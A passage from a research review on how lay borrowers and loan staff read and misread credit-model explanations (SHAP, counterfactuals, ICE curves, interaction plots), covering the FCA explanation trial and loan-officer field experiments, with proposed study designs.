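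| Question | SHAP | Counterfactual | ICE curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biggest impact | Supported | 7 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Help or hurt | Supported | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Effect of an increase | 4 of 9 | 1 of 9 | Supported |
| How to reach 50 | 3 of 9 | Supported | Supported |

All nine also assumed that the trends in Alex's ICE curves would hold for other applicants, which is safe only if the model has no relevant interactions.

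One participant thought that negative contributions meant "their values were low and we need to increase them". Seven thought that any feature in the smallest set of changes must have been important to the original score. But everyone understood that the changes in the counterfactual had to be made together, so the display Xuan and colleagues used seems to have prevented the mistake of making only some of them.

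Xuan and colleagues call these explanations "leaky", a term adapted from software engineering. A leaky explanation hides details for simplicity, including some that the reader needs to interpret it correctly. Each ICE curve, for example, holds the other features at one applicant's values. A reader who doesn't know this may assume that the same curve applies to everyone.

One of the "supported" entries is doubtful. Xuan and colleagues counted how to reach 50 as a question that ICE curves can answer, and all nine participants assumed that they could combine the effects of several curves to answer it. The curves can answer it if only one feature changes, but if several change, combining the effects works only when those features don't interact, and a neural network can contain interactions. The same assumption gave Omar a risk of −9%. The six features may have barely interacted in this model,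 but nobody could tell that from the curves.

The interviews don't show how harmful these mistakes are, because an unsupported conclusion can still be true. If the score rises steadily with on-time payments for everyone, a participant who misreads a SHAP chart will still give Alex good advice. None of the four questions was directly about an interaction.

### Why extra explanations did not correct the mistakes

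Xuan and colleagues next tried the simplest remedy, a dashboard showing all the explanations, which between them can answer the four questions. Many participants picked the explanation they found most intuitive and used it for everything. One had ranked the features by the steepness of their ICE curves and, when the SHAP chart seemed to match, took this as proof that the method worked. Another couldn't make sense of the SHAP chart, ignored it, and used the ICE curves to judge both importance and effects.

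Participants then used a chatbot in which a language model interpreted each question, chose a suitable explanation method and ran it on the credit model, so the answers came from actual calculations. The chatbot made information easier to get, but participants often kept their misreadings. One still believed that the features in a counterfactual were the important ones after reading a SHAP explanation. Another insisted on ranking features by their ICE curves because the curves also showed what would happen if a feature's value changed.

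The chatbot answered each new question without telling people why the earlier explanation couldn't answer it, so they had no reason to give up their first interpretation. Xuan and colleagues later built a version that does explain this and tested it on 316 people.

An earlier experiment from the same research group suggests that clear explanations can also lead people to unsupported conclusions. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, showed 200 people in the UK explanations of a model that predicted the risk of chronic disease. For each explanation, participants judged one statement they could settle from it and one they could not, choosing between "true", "false" and "cannot infer". They did better on the first kind of statement with feature importance charts and two-feature plots than with counterfactuals or a description of the model. But they also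 drew more unsupported conclusions from those charts and plots, and people who did so tended to be overconfident.

The models were a logistic regression and a small decision tree, so unfaithful explanations cannot account for the mistakes. Some participants may have disliked choosing "cannot infer", which was always the right answer to the second kind of statement. This dislike wouldn't explain why some explanations misled people more than others.

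### Plots of two features

A heatmap can show an interaction directly, with one feature on each axis and colour showing the prediction for each combination. Ruth's model would need only four squares, and she could see at once that the two with a single event are the risky ones.

In the interviews by Jin and colleagues, only a few of the 32 laypeople correctly interpreted such a heatmap, while all 32 found attributions easy to understand. Jin and colleagues do not report exactly how many interpreted the heatmap correctly, and the plots were paper mock-ups with placeholder content, so the finding suggests that people may misread these heatmaps but is not a reliable estimate of how often.

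Some participants objected to plots of a single feature because other features matter too. One pointed out that a small new house can sell for more than a large old one, so nobody could set a price from floor area alone. This example shows only that age also affects the price, which a plain sum of two curves could capture, though Jin and colleagues read it as a complaint about missing interactions. There would be an interaction if, for example, extra floor area added more value to a new house than to an old one. People can easily miss this difference in ordinary conversation, so a lender that asks customers whether they "understand that factors work together" won't learn much if they say yes.

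The 2023 experiment had a more hopeful result for two-feature plots, which showed how one person's predicted category would change as two features varied. Participants were better at reading direct facts from these plots than from counterfactuals, but they were also more likely to overinterpret the plots, for example by concluding that the two plotted features were the most influential of the seven. People may understand a plot of two possible outcomes for one person better than a coloured surface for a whole population, but no study has compared the two on the same readers.

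People with technical training also struggle to understand feature interactions. Only three of the machine-learning specialists who tried *FINCH* eventually felt that they understood its display of interactions. *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023) found a related problem with LIME, which can assign its numbers to ranges of a feature's values. The ranges changed from case to case because of interactions, which confused most users. They said they understood once the researchers explained the reason, but it had not been intuitive during the task.

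### How often a simple chart leaves something out

Misreading interactions matters less if they are rare. In *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations*, Gosiewska and Biecek (2020) looked for them in 5,600 explanations, using 28 datasets with four models and 50 cases for each. Their program compared the effect of fixing two features at once with the sum of the effects of fixing each alone, and treated a large difference as a sign of an interaction.

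Gosiewska and Biecek write that about 71% of the explanations contained interactions, but their published counts give about 36%. By model, the counts give 51% for random forests (averages of many decision trees), 46% for boosted trees that could combine up to three features, and 33% for boosted trees limited to pairs. The figure was 15% for boosted trees that used one feature each, although such models cannot contain interactions. Gosiewska and Biecek attribute these false alarms to correlations in the data.

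In the dataset of German credit records, the program found an interaction for 14 of 50 applicants with the random forest, 17 with the paired trees and 13 with the deeper trees. It correctly found none with the model that had no interactions. So a chart with one number per feature would have hidden a detectable interaction from roughly three applicants in ten. This is a small sample from one dataset, and the counts don't show how often the interaction was large enough to make someone's plan fail.

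More recently, *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh, 2026) tested whether similar attributions describe similar behaviour. Oh's method compares a feature's effect on its own with its effect once the applicant's other features are in place. Ruth's job change raises her risk by 10 points on its own but lowers it by 8 in context, so the method would label it "reversed". Omar's debt adds 2 points on its own and 16 in context, so it would be "amplified". Other labels cover features that act alone, duplicate another feature's effect, are switched off by an unmet condition, or have no relevant effect.

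Oh then looked at random forest models of insurance charges, wine quality, house prices and bicycle hire. Among pairs of features with nearly the same SHAP value, 45 to 57% had different labels. The comparison left out about three-quarters of the features, because they were labelled as having no relevant effect or their labels were uncertain, so the share might be different across all features. None of the four datasets was about credit. Still, this is good evidence that features with equal bars on a SHAP chart would often respond quite differently to a change.

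### What it costs to show the interaction

An explanation can report interactions as well as single features. Omar's would then have three numbers: 2 for the debt, 4 for the irregular income and 14 for the combination. To work out what happens if he pays off the debt, he has to subtract both the 2 and the 14, because a combination disappears when either part does. This gives the correct 9%. A reader who doesn't know this rule and subtracts only the 2 would expect 23%, which is further from the truth than the 16% Omar got from SHAP.

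The number of terms also grows quickly. A model with the 23 features of the home equity data has 253 possible pairs, and combinations can involve three or more features too. In *Succinct Interaction-Aware Explanations* (Xu, Cüppers and Vreeken, 2024), a model of bicycle hire with ten features has 1,024 possible groups of features, and 751 of them had a non-zero value for a single prediction. In a medical example from the same paper, the full list for one patient had 2,516 values and took 30 minutes to calculate, while SHAP took less than a second.

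Xu and colleagues propose sorting the features into a few groups and reporting one total for each. Their program looks for the division $\Pi$ that minimises

$$\Bigl(f(x)-\sum_{S\in\Pi}v(S)\Bigr)^2+\lambda\sum_{S\in\Pi}\frac{|S|\,(|S|-1)}{2}$$

Here $f(x)$ is the prediction and $v(S)$ is the effect of group $S$ taken alone, both measured from the average prediction. The first term is the error from treating the groups as independent. The second counts the pairs inside each group, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for each pair. Suppose the average for Ruth's model is 10%. Treating her two events separately predicts a gap from the average of 10 + 10 = 20 points instead of 2, a squared error of 324. Grouping them removes the error and adds a penalty of one $\lambda$, so the program groups them unless $\lambda$ is more than 324. To save time, it first tests each pair of features for an interaction,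 and it groups features only if a chain of interactions connects them.

To check the result, Xu and colleagues built new cases by mixing the features of two existing ones. They added up each feature's or group's contribution from its original case and compared the total with the model's real prediction. On a public credit dataset, the grouped explanations accounted for about 90% of the variation in the predictions, compared with 60 to 70% for each of SHAP, LIME and the full list of interactions. This shows how much information is lost when contributions from one applicant are applied to another, even if the arithmetic is perfect. A program did the adding, so the result doesn't show that a person would do better with groups.

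Ruth's grouped chart would have a single bar, "job change and move: +2", which would at least stop her from subtracting one event. But she couldn't use it to work out what happens when only the move drops out, unless it also split the 2 points into 20 from the separate effects and −18 from the interaction. With that split, she would have to do the same sum as Omar.

Even a correct interaction value can leave out information a reader needs. Oh gives an example that is easily adapted to credit. Suppose half of all applicants have warning flag A, half have flag B, and the flags are unrelated. One bank refuses anyone with at least one flag, and its applicant has both. Another bank refuses only people with both flags, and its applicant has just flag A. If refusal counts as 1 and approval as 0, the interaction value is −0.25 in both cases. Yet the first applicant must clear both flags to get a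 loan, while the second already qualifies and needs only to avoid flag B.

Oh's labels are meant to supply this missing information. On artificial data where the right answer was known, they were correct 86 to 88% of the time overall, but only about 75% for the two kinds of case in this example. Oh tested the labels against formulas, not on readers. From the label "Reversed", Ruth would learn that her job change has an odd effect, but not that the move is the reason. A second calculation can identify the interacting feature, but it makes the explanation longer.

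Bilodeau and colleagues suggest a simpler approach, deciding exactly what the user wants to know and running the model on those cases. Ruth's lender could run her record without the move and tell her that the result is 20%, so she would not have to interpret an interaction. But the lender would have to guess which changes she has in mind or let her ask.

### The missing experiment

Few studies have directly tested how well lay readers understand feature interactions in credit models. Xuan and colleagues studied a credit task but did not ask about interactions. Jin and colleagues showed people interaction plots, but for diabetes and house prices. *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction* (2021), a review, called for more user studies on how to convey interactions. None of the studies above measured whether ordinary borrowers can predict what a credit model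 with a known interaction will do.

An experiment could settle this by comparing Ruth's model with its twin, which lacks the interaction. Both predict 12% for her and produce the same SHAP chart, but once the move no longer counts, her model predicts 20% and the twin 11%. Researchers would randomly assign borrowers to see the prediction alone, a SHAP chart, a grouped chart with the interaction written out, a heatmap, or a sentence giving the new prediction after each single change. Half of each group would see output from Ruth's model and half from the twin. Omar's case would also need a twin, so that the result did not depend on one unusual pattern.

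Participants would then estimate Ruth's risk without the move, her risk without either event, and the risk of another applicant who has only changed jobs. They would also say whether moving house would make someone more likely to repay. They could answer "Cannot tell from this", but that would be wrong for some questions, so that people couldn't score well by always choosing it. Participants would state their confidence before learning the answers. About 160 people per group would usually be enough to detect a difference between 30% correct answers in one group and 45% in another.

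Mathematically, the people with SHAP charts can't tell the two models apart. But nobody knows how many of them would realise this, or whether a heatmap or an interaction term would help the others or just give them more to misread. If most people who saw the grouped chart or the heatmap answered correctly, lenders could keep interactions in their models and show them to applicants. If only the plain sentence worked, lenders would do better to answer applicants' questions directly. If even the sentence failed, the case for leaving interactions out would be stronger wherever they add little accuracy, which Schwartz and colleagues found was true of LendingClub loans.

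## Whether explanations help applicants spot wrong decisions

A right to challenge a refusal does little to help applicants who can't tell when a refusal is wrong. The most direct test of whether explanations help them tell is a trial by FCA staff and University of Warwick academics, which the FCA published in February 2025. People who saw more of the model's reasoning were worse at noticing its mistakes, unless the mistake was in the data.

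### Five credit card applications

The FCA recruited 8,860 UK adults from an online panel, and each judged five invented credit card applications. For each application, participants read the applicant's profile and imagined that it was their own and entirely accurate. Then they read the lender's message giving the decision and an explanation. They could accept the decision, challenge it or say they didn't know. The FCA warned them that the algorithm could make mistakes and paid them for each correct answer.

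The algorithm was a simple decision tree that the FCA had trained on credit files to predict whether a person would miss a scheduled payment in the next 12 months. The tree can be read directly, so explaining it did not require an approximation.

| Application | Some of the facts in the profile | Decision | What was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No debt collection accounts, income £40,000 | Accepted | Nothing |
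| 2 | Four debt collection accounts, 96% of credit limit used, income £21,117 | Refused | Nothing |
| 3 | No debt collection accounts, income £40,000 | Refused | The algorithm's data showed one debt collection account |
| 4 | One debt collection account, 11% of limit used, income £180,000 | Refused | The algorithm looked only at the debt collection account |
| 5 | One late payment, 80% of limit used, income £280,000 | Refused | The algorithm ignored income |

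The FCA randomly gave each participant one of four types of explanation for all five applications.

- The data-centric explanation listed all six pieces of information available to the algorithm, with their sources and the average for past applicants. It did not reveal which of the six the algorithm had considered.
- The features-based explanation listed only the features the algorithm had considered, how important each one was, and whether it had helped or hurt.
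- The combination added averages and sources to the features-based list.
- The fourth type was the combination plus the exact rule. For application 4, the rule was to refuse anyone with a debt collection account in the past 24 months.

The first column of figures in the results table shows the share of correct judgements with the data-centric explanation. The other columns show how many percentage points higher or lower each group scored.

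| | Data-centric | Features-based | Combination | Combination with rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five applications | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |
| 1: correct acceptance | 96% | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| 2: correct refusal | 94% | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3: wrong data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| 4: overreliance on one feature | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| 5: relevant feature ignored | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |

More than nine in ten people in every group challenged the refusal based on wrong data. This supports the argument that applicants can correct a lender's data without understanding its model. But the task was easier than in real life, because participants had the true figures in front of them, while a real applicant has to remember her own record or look it up. The profile in application 3 also seems to have been identical to the one in application 1, which the lender accepted. Because the order was random, about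 half the participants had already seen that acceptance when they reached application 3.

Errors in the model's logic were harder to catch, and people who saw the rule accepted more of them. The last two groups saw the same table, so the rule alone accounts for the difference between them, which was 12 points on application 4 and 5 points on application 5. The rule came straight from the model and was short enough to read in a few seconds. This result is a problem for the argument that lenders should use readable models so that applicants can challenge them.

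### Challenging for the right reason

In its message, the lender warned that it would reconsider only if the applicant gave a valid reason. Participants who challenged a decision therefore picked a reason from a list, and the FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025) reports the share who picked the right one. Multiplying that share by the share who challenged gives the share of all participants who did both.

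| Error | Data-centric | The other three explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong data | 64% | 74 to 76% |
| Overreliance on one feature | 15% | 9 to 11% |
| Relevant feature ignored | 31% | 14 to 17% |

On this measure, the shorter feature lists helped by at least 10 points when the data was wrong, instead of by at most 2. Many people in the data-centric group evidently felt that the refusal was wrong without noticing the false entry. An appeal that gave a reason other than the false entry might fail.

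The low figures for overreliance are less worrying than they look. Most people who challenged application 4 said that the algorithm had ignored something important. The FCA attributes this to the similarity between that answer and overreliance, which is fair, since an algorithm that uses only a debt collection account does ignore income.

In Application 5, the strangest case, the algorithm had ignored income. The data-centric group correctly gave this as the reason about twice as often as the other groups, even though their message didn't list what the algorithm had considered. The other groups had such lists and could have noticed that income was missing. The data-centric group probably thought that someone earning £280,000 ought to get a credit card, and guessed that the algorithm had overlooked the income. If so, they spotted the error by judging the applicant, with little help from the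 explanation.

### Why more explanation led to worse judgement

The FCA offers two hypotheses and calls both speculative. One is that errors stand out more when there is less to read. In application 3, the false entry was one of six rows in the data-centric table and the only row in the others. The FCA notes that this advantage might reverse if an algorithm considered many features. But this hypothesis cannot explain application 4, where the group with the longest table did best.

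The other hypothesis is that people who see how an algorithm reached its decision may look for confirmation that it followed its own logic, rather than ask whether the logic was any good. Someone who reads that the lender refuses anyone with a debt collection account can look at the profile, find the account and conclude that the decision was right. This hypothesis fits the results for the rule well.

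A reminder of the applicant's income could also explain some of the 6-point fall in the two groups without the rule. In the annex's messages for application 4, the data-centric table put the applicant's income of £180,000 next to the average of £43,166. The other tables left income out because the algorithm hadn't considered it. Participants had seen the income in the profile, but only the data-centric message reminded them of it while they were deciding. The reminder can't explain the further 12 points, because adding the rule did not remove anything from the table.

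An older set of experiments shows how much such a reminder can matter. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked 3,800 people in four experiments to estimate New York apartment prices with the help of a model. All participants saw the same predictions, but only some could see the model's formula. The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it badly overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms.

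In the first two experiments, people who could see the formula corrected this error less than people who couldn't, even though those who saw a formula with only two features were the best at predicting the model's output. The difference disappeared in the third experiment, where participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model. It came back in the fourth, except among people who also saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the formula overloaded people with detail, so they overlooked what was odd about the apartment.

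Showing an average beside an income more than four times as large may have had the same effect as that warning. The FCA could test this by adding the unused features to the combination table, marked as "not considered". If people then did as well as the data-centric group, the harm would have come from hiding the applicant's other circumstances rather than from revealing the logic.

### More confident, but no better at judging

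Participants who were worse at judging the decisions felt better informed. In the data-centric group, 62% agreed that they had enough information about how the lender had made the decision. Among those shown the combination plus the rule, 78% agreed, although this group made the most mistakes. Confidence was also lowest in the data-centric group, at 72%, compared with 76 to 78% in the others.

The FCA asked people only how confident they would feel about disagreeing with a decision if they thought it was wrong. Someone who seldom notices a wrong decision could truthfully answer "very confident". The FCA also asked this just once, at the end, so the result doesn't show that the most confident people were the ones who judged badly. The answers about having enough information are better evidence of a gap between how people felt and how well they did.

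The groups that understood the model better were worse at spotting errors in the algorithm's logic. The FCA showed participants application 2 again, told them that the refusal was correct and asked three questions about it, including which change would be most likely to get the application accepted. In the data-centric group, 67% correctly chose having fewer debt collection accounts, compared with 83 to 85% in the other groups.

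Every message explained that the algorithm did not decide alone and only helped staff find risky applications. When asked about the algorithm's role, only 46% of the data-centric group picked the correct description, and the share was 12 percentage points lower among people who saw the rule. The rule may have misled them because it ended with an instruction to reject the application, which sounds automatic. Scores hardly differed between groups on the last question, which was about the direction of a feature's effect. This result is hard to interpret because the main note describes a question about debt collection accounts, while the annex gives one about income.

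A features-based explanation can show that a debt collection account mattered most to the algorithm, but not whether it should have. A reader who takes "most important" as a justification is inferring something the explanation doesn't support. The confirmation hypothesis implies that many participants did something like this, though the FCA did not ask them about it directly.

The earlier health-risk experiment by Xuan and colleagues did measure such inferences, along with people's confidence in each answer. When the explanation gave enough information to judge a statement, 85% of people judged it correctly with two-feature plots, 68% with feature importance charts, 53% with counterfactuals and 50% with a description of the whole model. When the explanation did not give enough information, counterfactuals did best, but only 39% of people answered correctly, compared with the 33% expected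 from guessing among the three options.

People who were good at reading what an explanation stated were no better at recognising what it left out. "Cannot infer" was the right answer to four of the eight questions, but participants chose it less than twice on average. Those who drew unsupported conclusions were overconfident, but the effect was statistically significant only for feature importance charts and descriptions of the model.

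Xuan and colleagues asked participants what an explanation implied, and the FCA asked its participants whether a decision was right, so neither study replicates the other. But in both, explanations that made a fact about the model easier to understand also went with worse performance on a harder question. A lender that chose an explanation by surveying customers about clarity, or by giving them a short quiz on the main reason for a refusal, could easily pick the one that leaves them least able to challenge the refusal.

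### How far the trial can be trusted

Random assignment and a large sample make it unlikely that the differences on applications 4 and 5 arose by chance. Fewer than 2% of participants dropped out, at similar rates in each group, and the effects were much the same for men and women and across ages. How to interpret the scores is less certain.

The trial had no group that saw a refusal without an explanation. The FCA reasoned that it would learn little from asking people to judge decisions they knew nothing about. But people in such a group would still have seen the profile and the outcome, and the data-centric group may have relied mostly on these to catch errors in the logic. The trial therefore shows that some explanations worked better than others, but not whether any worked better than no explanation.

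Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, included a group without explanations, though the task was estimating house prices. All 236 participants saw an AI's prediction. Some also saw feature importance scores, a counterfactual with exact values, or a counterfactual with a range of values for each feature. Only the people given ranges estimated the true price significantly better than the group without explanations, but the three types of explanation did not differ significantly. None of them helped people anticipate the AI's predictions for new houses. People given ranges were also more willing to let the AI decide. That was usually sensible because the AI was more accurate than they were, but Röber and colleagues did not test whether anyone could tell when it was wrong.

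The FCA trial counted a decision as correct if it matched the researchers' own prediction of whether the applicant would miss a payment. This standard is uncontroversial for application 3, where the data was wrong. The applicant in application 5, however, had paid late, had paid off only 2% of her credit and was using 80% of a £2,000 limit, and her income of £280,000 was self-reported. A cautious lender might refuse her, and the FCA acknowledges that lenders set their own criteria. The explanations clearly made people more willing to accept this refusal, but that was a mistake only if the researchers were right about her.

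The mix of applications also matters, because three of the four refusals were wrong. A participant who challenged every refusal without reading anything would have scored 80%, which is higher than the average for every group except the data-centric one. The only correct refusal was obvious, since the applicant had four debt collection accounts, and nearly everybody accepted it. If most real refusals are sound, an explanation could also help by sparing people a hopeless appeal, but the trial could hardly test this.

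The study also did not test whether an explanation helps people qualify next time. The rule for application 5 was to refuse people who had a late payment, had paid off no more than 2% of their credit and were using more than 78% of their limit. The applicant was using 80%, so a small repayment would have meant the rule no longer applied to her, although the message didn't include what the tree's decision would then have been. The group that saw this rule did worst at challenging the decision, but it may have had the best information about what to change.

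Finally, the participants had not applied for anything. They could challenge a decision with one click, while a real appeal takes time and may feel humiliating. But people who need the money have more reason to look for a mistake. These differences could bias the results in either direction.

### Research on real refusals

There seems to be no published study of whether people who have actually been refused credit can tell from the notice that the decision was wrong. The closest is a survey of 2,199 cardholders from October 2025, reported by the payments news site PYMNTS in *63% of Cardholders Don’t Understand Credit Limit Decisions*. Nearly two-thirds had little or no understanding of how card issuers decide on requests for a higher limit. A third felt that at least one decision in the past three years had been unfair, as did nearly 60% of subprime borrowers, whose credit records are poor.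 The survey shows how people felt about these decisions, but some who felt wronged may have received a sound decision, and some who didn't may have missed an error.

Recent papers on refusal notices deal mostly with the notices' content. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) considers what an accurate list of reasons must do, given that US notices are meant to be educational. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) argues that when the model is complex, the conclusions applicants naturally draw from a counterfactual can be invalid, such as that the same change would work for people with a similar background.

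*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) studies refused requests for computer access and public benefits. It warns that an applicant who learns only one of three disqualifying reasons may fix it, reapply and be refused again. The same could happen with a credit notice that gives only the main reason. But the study's readers were language models, so it can't show how often people would make this mistake.

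Researchers can measure what real borrowers do with their accounts, rather than what they say they would do. *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?* (Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman, 2019) reports a field experiment with more than 400,000 people who had student loans. Homonoff and colleagues found that sending some of them messages saying they could look up their credit score reduced late payments and raised scores. The experiment did not involve refusals or explanations of a model.

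### What a decisive trial would measure

A lender could run a similar experiment on people it had just refused, randomly sending each of them one of several legally compliant notices. The first might contain only the standard reasons, the second would add the data the lender had used, and the third would add the rule or a target to meet. The group that received the first notice would provide much of the baseline that the FCA trial lacked.

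The hard part is finding out which refusals were wrong. Researchers couldn't rely on counting successful appeals, because people who never notice an error don't appeal. They would have to check a random sample of refusals in each group, whether or not the applicant had complained. For errors in the data, they could compare the lender's record with bank statements and credit files. After the appeal period ended, the lender would have to correct every error the researchers had found.

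Errors in the model are harder to establish. The lender could approve a random sample of applicants who narrowly miss its cut-off and see who repaid. This would cost money and would not show whether any particular refused applicant would have repaid, but it would show which kinds of applicant the model is inaccurate for. Researchers could then check whether refused applicants of those kinds were more likely to challenge the decision.

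The main results would be the share of wrong refusals that applicants challenged for the right reason and the share of sound refusals that they challenged. Researchers would also ask applicants how sure they were that the decision was right before telling them the answer, to compare each person's confidence with their accuracy. Over the following year, they would record who reapplied, who paid down debt because of the notice, and who was refused again.

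Such a trial would need to be large. If 5% of refusals were based on wrong data, and a better notice raised the share of those applicants who object from 20% to 30%, researchers would need about 290 such refusals in each group to detect the difference. To find them, they would have to check about 5,800 files per group. Homonoff and colleagues studied far more people, but checking a file takes much more work than sending a message.

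How often applicants challenge correct refusals matters as much as how often they challenge wrong ones. If a notice had increased both kinds of challenge by the same amount, it would have made applicants more willing to object but no better at telling which refusals were wrong.

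## Whether explanations help loan staff rely on models correctly

Like refused applicants, loan officers need to spot the model's mistakes, but they can also override the model. Two field experiments in lending suggest that explanations can help them override it in the right cases. Experiments with other people and tasks have been less encouraging.

### Fewer wasted overrides

Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025), in *The Power of Disagreement*, had human evaluators and an algorithm assess loan applications together. The evaluators had either limited or rich information about the applicant, and either saw the algorithm's rationale or didn't. Joint decisions were better than those either made alone, though the size of the benefit varied across the four scenarios.

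In an ASU News interview, *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, Tian Lu of Arizona State University says the algorithm was already highly accurate, so following it was usually sensible. The gains came from a fairly small set of cases in which evaluators corrected its mistakes. Seeing the rationale did not make evaluators disagree with the algorithm much more often, but it made their disagreements more likely to improve the decision. Joint decisions wrongly rejected fewer good borrowers without significantly increasing risky approvals.

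Evaluators did best when they reacted to what Wang, Zhang and Lu call self-contradiction, where the algorithm's reasons seem inconsistent with each other or with the case. For instance, an officer might see a recommendation to refuse a loan although nearly all the features on her screen favour the applicant. Other differences between how the evaluators and the algorithm reached decisions led to more disagreement but not better results.

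Disagreeing with the model too often made decisions worse, and a hypothetical example shows why. Suppose a model's recommendation is right for 900 of 1,000 applications, and an officer overrides it whenever the reasons look odd. If they look odd in 40 of the wrong cases and 20 of the right ones, her overrides raise the number of correct decisions to 920. If they look odd in 60 of the right cases instead of 20, the number falls to 880. When both kinds of mistake cost the same, overriding on a warning sign helps only if the model is wrong in more than half the cases where the sign appears.

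This warning sign worked for the evaluators in this experiment, but it might work less well with a model whose strange-looking reasons are often correct. Feature interactions can produce such reasons. In Sudjianto and Burakov's simulated data, 24 years of credit history correctly counted against one applicant because of an interaction. A sensible officer might take that for a mistake and override the model.

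### Explanations combined with more information

In *1 + 1 > 2?*, Lu and Zhang report a two-stage field experiment at a large Asian microloan company. Some loan officers saw 12 common facts about each applicant, such as income, home ownership and payment history. Others also saw about 60 more, including applicants' alcohol and tobacco purchases, phone use, spending on online games, and how often they went to malls or hospitals. *Better together* (2025), an article from Lu's business school, the W. P. Carey School of Business, gives the default rates.

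| Who decided | Default rate |
|---|---|
| The company before it introduced AI | nearly 12.8% |
| Loan officers with the large set of facts | 10.6% |
| AI alone with the large set | 5.2% |
| Loan officers with the large set, the AI and its explanations | 3.1% |

Officers who had both the extra information and the explanations beat the AI alone by 2.1 percentage points, or about 40% fewer defaults. The last two rows don't show that the explanations were responsible, because officers were added too. But Lu and Zhang found that officers improved on the AI only when they had both the extra information and the explanations.

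Lu and Zhang think the combination moved officers from quick, intuitive judgement to slower reasoning. When an explanation included an unfamiliar feature, officers connected it with facts they had overlooked, and some of those facts exposed a mistake by the machine. For example, the AI relied heavily on online gaming, which is more common among men, and this created a gender bias in its decisions. Officers who saw the explanations reconsidered such cases, and the gender gap shrank. Lu and Zhang suggest leaving borderline cases to the machine and giving staff the cases whose features form no clear pattern.

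These figures are promising but incomplete. The article omits the number of loans behind each percentage and the approval rates, which matter because a lender can also lower its default rate by refusing more people. Most loan officers never see data like an applicant's visits to malls, so the 12-fact condition may be closer to an ordinary bank, and there the explanations did not help officers outperform the machine. Lu and Zhang also worked on both field experiments, so another team should test whether the result holds with a different kind of lender.

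### People who chose not to look

In many banks, staff have to open an explanation to see it. *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026) tested whether people would choose to open one. Participants acted as loan officers and decided on real $10,000 loans from a private US lender. According to *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026), Chan recruited the 2,512 participants online, so they were not professional loan officers.

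Each participant considered pairs of loan requests from unemployed borrowers. In each pair, an AI put one borrower's chance of default below 10% and the other's above 90%. Participants could follow the AI and fund only the first borrower, or override it and fund both. Chan randomly chose some participants to earn a larger bonus if the loans were repaid, while the others' pay did not depend on repayment.

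In Chan's experiment, described in Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, about 80% of participants chose to see the AI's risk predictions, but only about 45% chose to see the explanations. Participants whose pay depended on loan repayment were keener than the others to see the predictions. But when the experiment drew attention to fairness, they were about 10 percentage points more likely to skip the explanations. This gap almost vanished when Chan replaced the borrowers' race and gender with arbitrary details, which in his preregistered plan, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (2025), were odd and even phone numbers. Chan concludes that the behaviour is consistent with wilful ignorance, in which people who stood to earn more by following the AI preferred not to find out whether it discriminated.

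People who learned that the AI penalised women or non-White borrowers were more likely to override it. If the AI's 90% prediction of default was accurate, they were probably funding a borrower who would default, which is a mistake under the usual definition of appropriate reliance. But US law bars lenders from discriminating by race or sex, so a bank should want its staff to notice when a model does. A model can predict accurately using factors the bank is not allowed to consider, and a test that counts only defaults would count an officer's objection to that model as an error.

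Chan's second experiment removed the fairness question. Participants considered a borrower with a two-year employment gap whose loan an AI had labelled high-risk. They said how much they would pay for an explanation of whether the gap had caused the label. They then learned for free that the borrower had spent the gap studying full-time for a professional certificate, and named a price again. This information made the explanation more useful, but the average offer fell by 25.6%. Offers rose, by 23.7%, only when Chan guided participants through the reasoning.

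For example, suppose half of the AI's high-risk labels come from employment gaps and half from missed payments, and 80% of the borrowers with either kind of label default. Ben should refuse them all, so an explanation of the label would not change his decision. Now suppose he learns that this borrower was studying, and that people who study during a gap default only 20% of the time. He should approve her if the gap caused the label and refuse her if missed payments did. Without an explanation he can only guess, and an explanation would reduce his error rate from 50% to 20%.

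Loan officers often learn things from applicants that are not in the model's data. In these cases, an explanation is most useful to them, but they will tend to skip it if they reason as Chan's participants did.

### Counterfactuals that helped when the AI was right

Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, asked 288 people online to accept or reject eight loan requests. Participants had no AI, an AI without explanations, or an AI with explanations based on similar cases, feature attributions, rules or counterfactuals. When there was an AI, they also saw its confidence in each prediction and its overall accuracy.

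People were no more accurate with feature attributions, the kind of explanation banks most often use, than in the other conditions. Counterfactuals improved overall accuracy, although people found them harder to understand. When the AI was right, counterfactuals made people more likely to follow it and reduced the mental effort of deciding.

This finding is encouraging about only one half of appropriate reliance, which is accepting the AI's correct advice. An explanation that makes people more likely to agree will raise accuracy whenever the AI is usually right, even if they miss its mistakes. People also followed the AI more and thought less hard when it showed high confidence, which helps only if its confidence is higher when it is correct. Cau and Spano cite an earlier stock-trading experiment in which people followed a confident but mistaken AI more often when it showed similar cases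 than when it showed attributions or rules.

The researchers also measured each person's "need for cognition", a tendency to seek out and enjoy hard thinking. High scorers were no more accurate than low scorers and did not find the task significantly less demanding. This suggests that a bank would not solve the problem by giving the explanations only to staff who enjoy hard thinking.

Explanations can also change how people judge later cases. Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2021), in *Expl(AI)ned*, ran an online experiment in which participants decided whether to invest money with borrowers who might not repay it. Participants saw up to ten personal characteristics of each borrower. They first made decisions without help and stated which characteristics they thought mattered. Then some received an AI's predictions with LIME explanations, and others only the predictions. Afterwards everyone stated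 their beliefs again and made more decisions.

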